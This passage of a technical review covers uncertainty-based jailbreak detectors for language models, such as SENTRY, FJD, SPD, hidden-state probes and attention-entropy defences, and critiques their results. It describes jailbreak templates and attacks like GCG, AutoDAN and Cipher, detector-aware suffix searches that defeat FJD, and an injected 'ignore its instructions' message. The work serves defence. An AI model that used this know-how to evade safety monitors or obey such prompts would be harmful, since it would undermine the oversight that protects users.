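The gradient of the loss is negative for the score of "Sure" and positive for the scores of all other tokens, so reducing the loss raises the score of "Sure" and lowers the others. The researchers offer this as a motivation for their detector, not as a proof. If continued indefinitely, the process would push the entropy to zero. Yet when they compared 1,000 successful attacks with 1,000 benign prompts, first-token entropy was generally higher for the attacks. Benign prompts usually left one or two likely candidates for the first token, while attacks left more.

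### Requests hidden in complicated grammar

Steindl, Schäfer and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of this idea in *Linguistic Obfuscation Attacks and Large Language Model Uncertainty*. They used an attack that parses a harmful sentence and applies rules to expand or rearrange it, so that the syntax obscures the request, until the model answers. They started from three requests, for bomb-making instructions, fake news and racist material, and gave the resulting prompts to the 7- and 70-billion-parameter chat versions of Llama 2. They sampled 25 replies to each prompt and estimated the entropy over those replies.

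Entropy was higher for the complicated prompts than for the plain ones, and simplifying the prompts lowered it again. The smaller model was more uncertain overall, but the complicated wording raised the larger model's uncertainty by more. Steindl and colleagues suggest that the larger model fits its training data more closely, so unusual wording has more effect on it.

The study used only three requests, all of them harmful. A convoluted but harmless request, such as one for a cake recipe, might also raise the entropy, so the study cannot separate the effect of evading a refusal from the effect of convoluted wording.

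### SENTRY

Three of the four researchers on that study later worked on SENTRY, the detector from Rubenbauer and colleagues. The target model first generates ten tokens, choosing the most likely token each time. SENTRY then calculates their TokenSAR score, which is their average surprisal, weighted by how much each token contributes to the meaning. The weights come from a similarity measure that uses word vectors, which are lists of numbers representing word meanings. SENTRY flags a prompt if its score is above the 75th percentile of the scores for benign prompts.

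The main test used 50 benign prompts written by DeepSeek-V3, another language model, and 50 adversarial prompts from h4rm3l, a toolkit that builds jailbreaks by combining ready-made disguises. For most models, the chosen template combined an unrestricted persona, colour names scattered through the text, an invitation to communicate in a cipher and a list of words the model must not use.

The scores below are interquartile means, which average only the middle half of the values. The last two columns give the share of requests that the model answered, according to a keyword search of the reply.

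| Model | Benign | Plain harmful | Adversarial | Plain harmful answered | Adversarial answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.42 | 0% | 94% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.44 | 0% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.16 | 0.23 | 1.22 | 6% | 100% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.74 | 0% | 94% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.59 | 62% | 100% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill 8B | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.81 | 94% | 100% |
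| Vicuna 13B | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.16 | 86% | 96% |
| Falcon3 7B | 0.21 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0% | 0% |

On six of the eight models, adversarial prompts scored roughly three to eight times as high as benign ones. The claim that refusals are nearly automatic fits Llama 2 and Falcon3 best, because plain harmful requests scored 0.01 and 0.02 on those models. It fits Llama 3.1 and 3.2 less well, because their replies to such requests were slightly less predictable than their replies to harmless questions.

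Vicuna is an exception, as the conflict argument would predict. It answered 86 per cent of the plain harmful requests, so it had little refusal training that a disguise could conflict with, and adversarial prompts scored lowest on this model. Rubenbauer and colleagues accept that SENTRY works only on models with effective safety training. No attack succeeded on Falcon3, and adversarial prompts scored low there because the model refused them confidently.

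The next table gives F1 for SENTRY, for the average surprisal of the ten tokens without TokenSAR's weights, and for Llama Guard 3 1B. The last column is the F1 of a detector that flags every prompt, calculated from the shares in the previous table.

| Model | SENTRY | Unweighted surprisal | Llama Guard 3 1B | Flagging everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.04 | 0.48 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
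| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.48 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.78 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill 8B | 0.75 | 0.00 | 0.26 | 0.79 |
| Vicuna 13B | 0.45 | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.76 |

The last column assumes that a plain harmful request counts as an attack if the model answered it, which is the only reading that fits the published figures. On Vicuna, for example, SENTRY had a recall of 0.33 and a precision of 0.70. If only the 48 successful adversarial prompts counted as attacks, that recall would mean it caught 16 of them. The threshold also flags about 12 benign prompts, so precision could not have exceeded 0.57.

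SENTRY clearly beat the trivial detector on the four Llama models and narrowly beat it on Mistral. It did worse than the trivial detector on DeepSeek and Vicuna, where most of the prompts counted as attacks.

The weighting made no difference on Llama 2, where the unweighted score had the same precision and recall as SENTRY. It helped on Llama 3, where both scores detected all 50 attacks but the unweighted one raised about 44 false alarms, compared with 19 for SENTRY. It made the result worse on Vicuna. The gap between the benign and adversarial means also depends on the similarity measure. On Llama 3, the means were 0.19 and 0.31 with a neural network that compares sentences, and 0.13 and 0.45 with word vectors. Rubenbauer and colleagues chose word vectors after seeing this comparison.

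A larger test used 200 prompts of each class based on XSTest, which pairs unsafe requests with safe ones that sound similar. SENTRY's F1 for attacks was between 0.77 and 0.82 on the Llama models and Mistral, 0.59 on Vicuna and 0.35 on Falcon3. Llama Guard's F1 was lower on all seven models, but it again had only ten tokens of each reply to classify.

### The attack or the template?

The 50 adversarial prompts for a given model use the same template to disguise the request, so they differ only in the request at the end. The experiment used two templates. Rubenbauer and colleagues tried nine of h4rm3l's ten highest-ranked templates on Llama 3, where they succeeded on between 1 and 47 of 50 requests, and kept the best. That template had little effect on Llama 2, so they switched to another, which scatters tildes through the text and asks for the voice of an evil villain.

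Such templates require an unusual kind of reply. A model that has to write in a cipher, stay in character and avoid several common words will produce less predictable text whether or not the request is harmful. The paper does not report the obvious control, which is to put harmless requests into the same templates.

In the published results for DeepSeek, the first and third quartiles of the adversarial prompts' scores are both 0.81. At least half of these prompts therefore had practically the same score, although their requests differed. The most likely reason is that the replies began with the same ten tokens, so the score on this model seems to depend on the template and not on the request.

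On Llama 3, Rubenbauer and colleagues also scored replies of up to 250 tokens. The mean for adversarial prompts was 0.45, compared with 0.44 for ten tokens, and the mean for benign prompts was 0.13, compared with 0.15. If the uncertainty came from choosing between refusing and complying, it should mostly disappear once the reply starts, so the average over a long reply should move towards the benign level. An odd format would keep the surprisal high throughout, which is closer to what happened. The result doesn't rule out a conflict that continues through the whole reply, but it makes the format a serious rival explanation.

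The study may also overcount successful attacks. Rubenbauer and colleagues first tried using Llama 3 as a judge, but it refused to assess 33 of 50 harmful replies, so they instead searched the first two sentences of each reply for seven refusal phrases, including "I cannot" and "I can't". The main template forbids the model to use the word "cannot", so a refusal in other words would count as a successful attack. Ten tokens also rarely reach a second sentence, so the search may miss refusals from models that write the requested opening and then refuse. Rubenbauer and colleagues say that the keyword search is not ideal for Mistral and Vicuna, which have no standard refusal phrase. Mistral may therefore have answered fewer than the reported 62 per cent of plain harmful requests.

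### A threshold from 50 prompts

In use, SENTRY's threshold may flag far more than a quarter of benign prompts. To check whether 50 benign prompts were enough, Rubenbauer and colleagues scored 2,000 prompts on Llama 3, taken from a public collection of conversations. They counted a prompt as benign if the model did not refuse it.

| Llama 3 8B | First quartile | Interquartile mean | Third quartile |
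|---|---|---|---|
| 50 benign prompts | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.21 |
| 2,000 benign prompts | 0.13 | 0.24 | 0.34 |
| 50 adversarial prompts | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.61 |

The small sample seems to generalise less well than they conclude. Its threshold is 0.21, but the mean uncertainty in the larger sample is 0.24, so SENTRY would probably flag more than half of the larger sample's prompts. Raising the threshold to 0.34 would bring false alarms back to a quarter, but SENTRY would then miss about a quarter of the attacks. The larger sample may include harmful prompts that the model answered, since it was built around harmlessness. But few real users write like DeepSeek-V3, and they also send a mixture of prompts.

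### Confidence in the first token

*LLM Jailbreak Detection for (Almost) Free!* introduces Free Jailbreak Detection (FJD), which flags a prompt if the probability of the most likely first token of the reply is below a threshold. The model already calculates this probability to generate its reply, so the check takes almost no extra time.

Raw confidence is often a poor signal, so FJD makes two changes. One is to add a short instruction before the prompt, such as "You are a good Assistant." This tends to raise the model's confidence more on benign prompts than on jailbreaks. The researchers found that the instruction influences the first token of the reply more when the prompt is benign, and they attribute this to jailbreaks taking up most of the model's attention.

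FJD also divides the model's raw scores by a number called the temperature before converting them to probabilities. This can change which of two prompts the model appears to answer more confidently. In the paper's example, the model gives three tokens the scores 10, 9 and 1 after one prompt, and 10, 8 and 8 after another. The likeliest token has a probability of 0.73 for the first prompt and 0.79 for the second. At a temperature of 2, these become 0.62 and 0.58, so the order reverses. The figure falls more for the second prompt because the remaining probability is split evenly between two other tokens, a pattern that the researchers say is typical of jailbreaks. They chose the temperature for each model using labelled attacks, so FJD needs some examples in advance.

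The following table gives the AUROC for prompt perplexity, first-token confidence with temperature alone, and full FJD, in that order. The benign prompts came from three collections of conversations, reasoning problems and language tasks. AutoDAN is the version that uses a genetic algorithm, and Cipher is an attack that gives a few encoded examples followed by the encoded request.

| Attack | Llama 2 7B | Vicuna 7B | Guanaco 7B |
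|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 0.97 / 0.99 / 1.00 | 0.99 / 0.03 / 0.73 | 0.98 / 0.96 / 0.95 |
| AutoDAN | 0.82 / 0.89 / 0.96 | 0.75 / 0.17 / 0.80 | 0.80 / 0.71 / 0.89 |
| PAIR | 0.27 / 0.95 / 0.98 | 0.32 / 0.55 / 0.90 | not tested |
| Cipher | 0.01 / 0.96 / 0.99 | 0.03 / 0.80 / 0.86 | 0.02 / 0.49 / 0.83 |
| Hand-written, pitting obedience against safety | 0.53 / 0.92 / 0.96 | 0.53 / 0.43 / 0.80 | 0.53 / 0.56 / 0.83 |

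First-token confidence worked well on Llama 2, which has strong safety training. On Vicuna it ranked GCG prompts and benign prompts in almost exactly the wrong order, because the average suffix made the model more confident than 97 per cent of benign prompts did. As in the bottom row of the invented example, the search found suffixes that left little trace of a refusal. AutoDAN also raised Vicuna's confidence above the benign level.

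Perplexity was best against GCG on Vicuna and Guanaco, but it failed completely against Cipher. Cipher prompts have a fixed format and predictable examples, so their perplexity is lower than that of nearly all benign prompts. A defender could flag prompts with very low perplexity instead, but that would require knowing which attack to expect.

Which of the two signals works better also varies among hand-written attacks. On Llama 2, the AUROC for a prompt that told the model not to refuse was 0.01 with perplexity and 0.90 with first-token confidence. For a prompt that split the harmful request into pieces, it was 0.93 with perplexity, 0.61 with first-token confidence and 0.81 with FJD. Perplexity works well when the attacker's text looks strange, and first-token confidence works well when the model still has some tendency to refuse.

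FJD does better than raw confidence mainly because of the added instruction. Against AutoDAN on Vicuna, the AUROC was 0.16 with neither the instruction nor the temperature change, 0.17 with temperature alone and 0.79 with the instruction alone. The wording of the instruction matters less, since even "Let's think step by step" raised the AUROC against AutoDAN on Llama 2 from 0.89 to 0.96. Averaging the confidence over up to ten tokens of the reply improved some results but worsened detection of AutoDAN on all three models.

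The researchers also replaced the written instruction with a learned one, a set of numbers fed to the model in place of words. They trained it on GCG and AutoDAN examples to make the first-token distribution flat for attacks and concentrated for benign prompts. This raised the AUROC against AutoDAN on Vicuna to 0.997 and the AUROC against Cipher, which was not in the training data, from 0.86 to 0.93. The resulting detector is closer to a trained classifier than to a measurement of natural uncertainty.

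### A classifier for the first five tokens

SPD, the detector from Candogan and colleagues, is a trained classifier. It takes the surprisals of the 50 most likely tokens at each of the first five positions in the reply and passes these 250 numbers to a support vector machine, which learns a boundary between two classes from labelled examples. SPD can therefore use the shape of each distribution, not only its entropy or highest probability.

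The main test used only attacks that Llama Guard had classified as successful. The benign prompts were ordinary instructions from AlpacaEval and short factual questions from QNLI.

| Prompts flagged by SPD | Llama 2 7B | Vicuna 13B |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | 99.8% | 99.0% |
| AutoDAN | 100% | 95.8% |
| PAIR | not tested | 79.3% |
| PAP (rewrites requests using persuasion techniques) | not tested | 84.0% |
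| Benign, AlpacaEval | 0.3% | 12.5% |
| Benign, QNLI | 0% | 11.7% |

These results are much better than SENTRY's, but SPD was trained on examples of every attack in the test. With only one example of each attack type, it still caught 97 per cent of attacks on Llama 2 and flagged 0.3 per cent of benign prompts. On Vicuna, with the same number of examples, it caught 76 per cent of attacks and flagged 23 per cent of benign prompts. As with SENTRY and first-token confidence, the model with stronger safety training was easier to protect.

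SPD also works when a provider reveals only the five most likely tokens at each position. In that case, Candogan and colleagues read 25 positions instead of five. This version caught 85 to 91 per cent of attacks on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o mini, and it flagged 10 to 13 per cent of benign prompts. The GPT-4 test included only 40 attacks.

The most revealing experiment trained SPD on some attacks and tested it on others. The table gives the share of attacks caught on Vicuna.

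| Attacks in the training data | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR | PAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 98% | 0% | 5% | 36% |
| AutoDAN | 0% | 99% | 0% | 3% |
| PAIR | 34% | 13% | 83% | 84% |
| GCG and PAIR | 99% | 2% | 71% | 68% |

SPD mostly missed attacks of an unfamiliar kind, although training on PAIR was enough to catch PAP, which also uses a language model to rewrite the request. These misses suggest that attacks don't all raise the model's uncertainty in the same way. Part of the failure may come from the classifier, a type of support vector machine that judges a new prompt by its closeness to the training examples and may overlook a similar change of a different size. Even so, GCG and AutoDAN evidently leave different patterns in the reply. Candogan and colleagues point out that retraining takes seconds, so a defender can quickly add a new attack after someone discovers it.

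SPD can also mistake harmless prompts on an unfamiliar subject for attacks. With no programming tasks in its training data, it flagged 68 per cent of harmless programming prompts on Vicuna but only 0.2 per cent on Llama 2. After Candogan and colleagues added 200 harmless programming examples, the Vicuna figure fell to 9 per cent.

One of their experiments bears on whether these scores measure the reply's format. GCG and AutoDAN push the model to begin with "Sure, here is", so SPD might have learned only to recognise that opening. Candogan and colleagues asked for the same opening in their benign prompts, and 96.5 per cent of the replies used it. The false positive rate on Vicuna fell from 11.8 to 0.5 per cent, so the phrase alone does not trigger the detector. An explicit request for a simple opening makes the first tokens easier to predict. Ciphers, personas and forbidden words could make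 them harder to predict, and the experiment does not cover these, so the doubt about SENTRY remains.

### Attacks that take the detector into account

An attacker who knows about the detector can search for a suffix that also evades it. When the FJD researchers ran a version of GCG that optimised suffixes on Vicuna 7B with FJD in place, FJD's AUROC fell to 0.48, no better than guessing. Suffixes optimised in the same way on Llama 2 or Guanaco and then used on Vicuna were much easier to detect, with AUROCs of 0.90 and 0.89. The researchers suggest keeping the detection method secret, but this helps only until an attacker works it out.

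Candogan and colleagues reached a more optimistic conclusion with a different attack on Llama 2. They added a penalty to GCG for the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the first-token distribution and the average distribution for benign prompts. Ordinary GCG usually succeeded within 20 to 300 steps, but the penalised version did not succeed within 500 steps on any harmful request they tried. They suggest that harmful replies are inherently unnatural for a safety-trained model, so an attacker may be unable to get one while keeping the distribution normal.

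A failed search is weak evidence that no such suffix exists, especially with a search as crude as GCG. The penalty may also have been stricter than necessary. Single benign prompts diverged from the benign average by 0.03 to 0.62, and ordinary GCG attacks diverged from it by 0.2 to 0.5. By this measure, the successful attacks were already within the normal range, so an attacker would not have to match the average to pass for an ordinary user.

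## Is the signal clearer inside the network than at its output?

An optimised suffix works by changing the probabilities at the start of the reply, so a detector that uses them relies on something the attacker is deliberately altering. The model computes those probabilities over dozens of layers, and an attack may be easier to detect in the earlier ones. Some researchers have therefore tried measuring uncertainty in the middle layers.

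### Reading a prediction from a middle layer

A language model is a stack of layers. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, has 32. Each layer adds an update to the hidden state, the list of numbers at every token:

hidden state after layer ℓ = hidden state before layer ℓ + update from layer ℓ

Each layer updates a token's hidden state using the hidden states of earlier tokens, so by the last layer it reflects the text up to that point. The logit lens takes the hidden state from a middle layer, skips the remaining layers and converts it into a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Applying this at each layer gives a series of provisional next-token distributions, each with its own entropy.

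The technique comes from *interpreting GPT*, a 2020 blog post by the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist, who applied it to a version of GPT-2 with 48 layers. The early layers gave nonsense or rough guesses at the right kind of word, and later layers refined these guesses. After the words "model with 175", the actual next word was "billion", but a middle layer favoured "million" and the final layers predicted a comma. In a passage where the correct next word was a repeat of "plasma", it became the top guess only in the very last layers. Nostalgebraist warned that the lens shows only some of the information in a hidden state.

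The logit lens can also mislead. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) reports that on BLOOM and OPT 125M, the lens's top prediction in more than half the layers was often the token the model had just read. On GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens consistently favoured some tokens over others. Its average distribution was 4 to 5 bits away from the final one at most layers, whereas the average distributions of a small and a large Pythia model differed by only 0.0068 bits. The paper therefore proposes a tuned lens, which learns a correction for each layer that brings its distribution as close as possible to the final one.

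They also used the lens to detect prompt injections. They gave Pythia 12B nine multiple-choice tasks, with and without an added message telling it to ignore its instructions and print a particular wrong answer. They recorded the probability of each answer at every layer and fitted an anomaly detector to the records from normal prompts only. The detector's AUROC was perfect or nearly perfect on five tasks and lower on the other four. The detector did worse on most tasks when it used the plain logit lens.

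A simpler method, which measured how far a middle layer's hidden state lay from those of normal prompts, was also perfect on the same five tasks, and the tuned lens beat it on only one of the nine tasks. Converting the hidden state into word probabilities therefore seems to add little for this purpose. Belrose and colleagues report no control in which a harmless sentence replaced the injection. The detector might have flagged such a sentence too, because it would also break the task's fixed format.

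### The direction of entropy along a prompt

Nikolenko and colleagues track entropy from token to token at a fixed layer. They do this at eight evenly spaced layers, including the first and last, in each of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-7b. They compare scores based on the level of entropy, such as its average, with scores based on its direction.

Suppose the entropies at five positions are 5, 4, 4.5, 3 and 2. The average is 3.7. Kendall's τ, one of the direction scores, compares every pair of positions. The later value is lower in nine of the ten pairs and higher in one, so τ is (1 − 9) ÷ 10, or −0.8. Reversing the order of the values would leave the average at 3.7 but change τ to +0.8. Another score, monotonicity, measures how consistently entropy moves in one direction.

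The test paired each of three harmful collections with each of two everyday benign ones, UltraChat and the benign part of WildJailbreak. The table gives the average AUROC over the six pairs.

| Score | Depth | Llama | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity | about 69% | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.76 |
| Monotonicity | last layer | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.66 |
| Kendall's τ | about 69% | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
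| Kendall's τ | last layer | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| Average entropy | about 69% | 0.66 | 0.86 | 0.66 |
| Average entropy | last layer | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.64 |

These figures come from the study's layer-by-layer results. Those results never fall below 0.5, so the study seems to have used each score in whichever direction worked better. With one fixed direction per model, Gemma's last-layer figures drop to 0.57 for monotonicity and 0.46 for τ.

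Entropy fell along harmful prompts on Llama and Qwen but rose on Gemma. Nikolenko and colleagues describe the method as training-free because it uses no classifier, but applying it to a new model would still require labelled harmful and benign prompts to find out whether rising or falling entropy is suspicious. They chose the 69 per cent depth because it was the best on average across the three models, and they call that part of the analysis exploratory.

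They conclude that the signal is concentrated between about 50 and 85 per cent of the way through the network and weakens sharply at the last layer. This holds for Gemma, but on Llama monotonicity had already reached 0.93 at 12 per cent depth and barely changed until the last layer, and on Qwen it fell by only 0.01 at the last layer.

Average entropy was unreliable at 69 per cent depth. On the pair UltraChat and AdvBench, its AUROC was 0.89 on Qwen, 0.67 on Llama and 0.62 on Gemma. But at the last layer, which produces the model's real predictions, it scored 0.91 on Llama and 0.92 on Qwen. A defender could therefore have come within 0.04 of the best middle-layer result on both models without using the logit lens. On Gemma, the highest entropy at any single token scored between 0.80 and 0.86 at every layer after the first, which is better than monotonicity scored at any layer.

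### Benign prompts that resemble harmful ones

Monotonicity's average AUROC fell below chance on all three models when Nikolenko and colleagues replaced the everyday benign prompts with the harmless half of JailbreakBench. The table lists these results for each harmful collection, alongside the results against UltraChat. The AdvBench figures in the last column are calculated from the published averages.

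| Harmful collection | Against UltraChat (Llama / Qwen / Gemma) | Against JailbreakBench's harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 0.97 / 0.94 / 0.74 | 0.53 / 0.55 / 0.47 |
| HarmBench | 0.96 / 0.93 / 0.73 | 0.42 / 0.36 / 0.45 |
| StrongREJECT | 0.79 / 0.80 / 0.70 | 0.09 / 0.12 / 0.39 |

Kendall's τ also fell below chance, to averages of 0.35, 0.42 and 0.32. Nikolenko and colleagues list four of the harmless prompts that the detector scored as harmful on Llama. One asks for an email that requests a user's login credentials, which is arguably harmful. Others ask how to dispose of hazardous medical waste and how to approach immigration authorities after overstaying a visa. All four had a τ between −0.64 and −0.69, a steep fall in entropy.

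Nikolenko and colleagues call the control a diagnostic, not a failure. They say the score can only compare prompts with a chosen set of benign ones, not detect malicious content in absolute terms. They add that the drop does not imply more false positives in ordinary use, where most benign prompts are routine requests. That is reasonable for routine requests, but people also ask chatbots about medical waste and visas, and those users would get the false alarms.

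The harmful collections also limit what the study can show about jailbreaks, because Nikolenko and colleagues did not wrap the plain requests in role-plays, ciphers or suffixes. The Llama and Gemma versions they used are base models with no chat or safety training, so the signal in those two models cannot come from a conflict between refusing and complying. Nikolenko and colleagues list tests on safety-trained models, and on prompts labelled by whether the model refused, as future work.

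Prompt length is a plausible explanation that the study does not rule out. The main text defines monotonicity as the share of steps in which entropy moves in the harmful direction, but the appendix defines it as the upward share of all the movement in entropy. The published scores fit the appendix. The request for a login-credentials email has about a dozen tokens and a score of 0.297, which no share of so few steps can equal. Under the appendix's definition,

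upward share = ½ + (last entropy − first entropy) ÷ (2 × total movement)

Total movement is the sum of the sizes of all rises and falls, so it grows with the number of tokens. If entropy falls from 8 nats to 3 in two prompts, and total movement is 10 nats in the shorter prompt and 100 in the longer one, their upward shares are 0.25 and 0.475. The shorter prompt seems to have a much stronger downward trend, although entropy falls by 5 nats overall in both.

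Short harmful requests would then stand out from longer everyday messages but not from JailbreakBench's harmless prompts, which are also short. Length could even explain the results far below chance, if StrongREJECT's requests tend to be longer than the harmless prompts. A result from the first layer also suggests that length matters. The highest entropy at any token in that layer separated harmful from benign prompts on Llama with an AUROC of 0.93. A maximum over all tokens depends on how many there are, and because the model has done almost no processing by the first layer, the score can reflect little beyond length and vocabulary. Nikolenko and colleagues acknowledge that prompt length affects entropy.

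The logit lens adds some doubt. Belrose and colleagues describe a version that rescales the hidden state before converting it into logits, but the formula in the Nikolenko study omits this step. If the software omits it too, the entropy depends partly on how large the numbers in the hidden state are, because doubling them doubles every logit, which makes the distribution more concentrated without changing the order of the tokens. Nikolenko and colleagues recommend trying a tuned lens in future work.

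### Training a classifier on hidden states

Other researchers train a small classifier, called a probe, to find the useful pattern in the hidden states. Yigit, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Real-Time Jailbreak Detection via Safety-Weighted Semantic Entropy Probes*, build on semantic entropy, which is the entropy over groups of replies that mean the same thing. Computing it for every incoming prompt would mean generating several replies each time, so they do the sampling and grouping in advance. They then calculate an entropy score that takes safety into account and train probes to predict it from the hidden states. In use, the probe needs only a single pass over the prompt and gives its estimate before the model writes anything.

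The safety weighting matters because semantic entropy is near zero both when a model always refuses and when it always gives the same harmful answer.

With 9,697 harmful and 7,000 benign prompts, probes that read several layers of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct at once reached an AUROC of 0.989 and an accuracy of 96.7 per cent. Calling every prompt harmful would have given 58 per cent accuracy. Yigit and colleagues report that the probes need a hundredth of the computation of defences based on repeated sampling.

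The probe's AUROC of 0.989 and monotonicity's 0.94 support different claims. Monotonicity is a fixed formula, so if it separates two sets of prompts, their entropy behaves differently, whatever the cause. A probe has many adjustable weights and uses anything in the hidden states that helps predict its target. Because the target here includes the safety of the replies, a probe could do well by recognising harmful subjects without estimating how uncertain the model is. Its score shows that the hidden states contain information about the target, but not what that information is.

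In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) investigated what such probes learn. Their probes predicted harmfulness directly from the last layer's hidden state, and their accuracy exceeded 98 per cent when they were trained and tested on the same pair of collections. A naive Bayes classifier, which only counts words and short phrases, usually exceeded 95 per cent on the same data. Probes trained on a different harmful collection recognised 0 to 31 per cent of the requests in HarmBench and 0.4 to 43 per cent of those in AdvBench.

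They then had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of the test prompts while keeping the grammar, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still classified most of these harmless prompts as harmful, and their accuracy fell from about 99 per cent to between 8 and 37 per cent. When GPT-4o also rephrased the harmless prompts, accuracy on the AdvBench and HarmBench versions recovered to between 83 and 100 per cent. The probes had evidently learned to recognise the phrasing of the harmful collections. These experiments did not include probes trained on entropy scores, but such probes could learn the same shortcut whenever the harmful and benign prompts come from different sources.

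Disguising a harmful request causes a further problem. In *Before the Last Token*, Doda (2026) trained probes on plain harmful and benign prompts, applied them to the hidden state at the prompt's last token, and tested them on new harmful requests, both plain and wrapped in jailbreak templates.

| Model | Plain harmful requests caught | Same requests caught in a jailbreak template | Harmless but harmful-sounding prompts flagged |
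|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 95% | 72% | 23% |
| Mistral-7B | 95% | 87% | 33% |
| OLMo3-7B | 95% | 64% | 36% |

In every missed attack where Doda could locate the original request, the probe flagged the prompt at that point, but the signal had faded by the last token. A rule that flagged a prompt if any token looked harmful caught every jailbreak, but it also flagged every harmless prompt.

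Doda did better with the whole sequence of hidden states. He fitted one statistical model to the sequences from harmful prompts and another to those from benign prompts, then scored each new prompt by comparing how likely its sequence was under each model. This caught 97 to 98 per cent of the wrapped requests and reduced false alarms to between 6 and 15 per cent, although the training data contained no jailbreaks. The result supports the idea of following a signal along the prompt, which Nikolenko and colleagues applied to entropy. Doda presents the method as a diagnostic tool. He leaves tests on attacks matched for length, and on attackers who know about the method, to future work.

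Other trained probes have held up better. In tests on seven open models, *Quantifying Large Language Model Attacks Through the Lens of Model Cognition* reports up to 99 per cent accuracy from probes on middle layers, and over 94 per cent under attack from a detector that combines layers at several depths. The harmful features remained detectable even when the model complied. *TrajGuard* (2026), however, finds that the hidden states of attack prompts shift only slightly towards those of openly malicious requests and overlap with those of benign ones. The hidden states during the reply reveal the attack more reliably.

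### Attention entropy

Some defences calculate entropy from the model's attention, which is a different quantity from the uncertainty of its predictions. Attention is the mechanism by which a layer draws on earlier tokens. At each position, it gives the tokens read so far weights that add up to one, and it does this several times in parallel, in units called heads. If αⱼ is the weight on token j, the attention entropy at that position is

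−Σⱼ αⱼ ln αⱼ

Attention entropy uses the same formula as next-token entropy, but the sum runs over tokens already in the text instead of every token that could come next. A low value means that most of the attention weight is on a few earlier tokens, and a high value means that it is spread widely. Neither value measures how sure the model is about the next word. After a long list of sales figures, a model might spread its attention over the whole list and still be nearly certain that the next word is "total". The maximum possible entropy also grows as the text gets longer, because there are more tokens to spread the weight over.

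Pu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *MirrorShield*, deal with this by comparing each prompt with harmless "mirrors" of it. A language model fine-tuned for the task writes candidate prompts with about the same length and grammar but new content, and a classifier keeps those that meet the requirements. The defence then calculates

relative input uncertainty = (difference between two mirrors) ÷ (difference between the prompt and a mirror)

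where each difference is in attention entropy. For a harmless prompt, the two differences should be about equal and the ratio near 1. For an attack, the bottom one should be much larger and the ratio well below 1. The defence flags prompts that fall below a threshold and simplifies them until they pass.

Across ten attacks, the average success rate fell from 32 to 0.6 per cent on Llama 2, from 73 to 3.6 per cent on Vicuna and from 73 to 2.2 per cent on Mistral. The method depends heavily on matching lengths. When Pu and colleagues dropped the length requirement, every attack in that test succeeded as often as it did with no defence.

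The method's accuracy also depends heavily on the threshold. On 100 benign prompts and 100 attacks, accuracy was 97 per cent with a threshold of 0.80 and 75 per cent with 0.90. Part of the reason may be that the score divides one small difference by another. If two mirrors differ by 0.05, an attack that differs from its mirror by 0.60 scores 0.08, and a harmless prompt that differs from its mirror by 0.08 scores 0.63, so the defence would flag both. Pu and colleagues also warn that the method may miss subtle attacks that leave attention patterns unchanged.

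Dang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TERM*, take the baseline from the prompt itself, much as CPD Online takes its baseline from the system prompt. They argue that raw attention entropy is a poor sign of risk because a harmless prompt may spread attention widely, while an attack that uses a short template or a code may concentrate it. While the model writes its reply, TERM therefore tracks

deviation = attention entropy over recent tokens − attention entropy at the end of the prompt − a small margin

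It rescales the deviation to allow for differences between prompts and accumulates it over the reply, so that a lasting rise counts for more than a spike. The accumulated value, C, sets how strongly TERM interferes with the model. TERM multiplies the chosen layer's update for the most recent tokens by 1 − βC, where β is a constant, and the multiplier cannot fall below −1. A multiplier of 1 leaves the update unchanged, 0 removes it, and −1 reverses it.

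| Model | Attacks resisted, no defence | Attacks resisted, TERM | Harmless prompts refused, no defence | Harmless prompts refused, TERM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 38% | 97% | 5.6% | 1.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41% | 98% | 5.0% | 0.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 30% | 89% | 13.7% | 6.8% |

These are averages over seven kinds of attack and two collections of harmless prompts on sensitive subjects. The gains were smaller on some other models, and on Qwen3-8B the share of attacks resisted rose only from 67 to 68 per cent. Without the prompt baseline, TERM on Llama still resisted 94 per cent of attacks but refused 78 per cent of the harmless prompts, so the comparison with the prompt prevents many needless refusals. TERM never labels a prompt as an attack. Dang and colleagues say that C is a control signal, not a measure of harmfulness, because harmless replies can also raise it.

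They chose the layer to monitor by measuring how well attention entropy separated harmful requests from benign prompts at each depth. In nine models, the best layers were mostly early and middle ones, with AUROCs close to 1.0. But the benign prompts were all school maths problems from the GSM8K dataset. These differ from harmful requests in topic, format and probably length, so almost any measurement of the text would separate the two groups.

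## What happens when the attack is written in ordinary language?

People can write a jailbreak entirely in everyday English, for example by asking a chatbot to play a character or by spreading a request over several messages. Prompt perplexity barely distinguishes such attacks from harmless prompts. Suppose a 200-token prompt asks for a scene in which a chemist teaches an apprentice to make soap, and its perplexity is 20. If the writer changes "soap" to "explosives" and the new word has 3 nats more surprisal, the average surprisal per token rises by 0.015 nats and the perplexity by 0.3. A model should refuse the new request, but the change in perplexity is far smaller than the usual difference between two harmless prompts. Even in a ten-token window containing the new word, the average surprisal would rise by only 0.3 nats.

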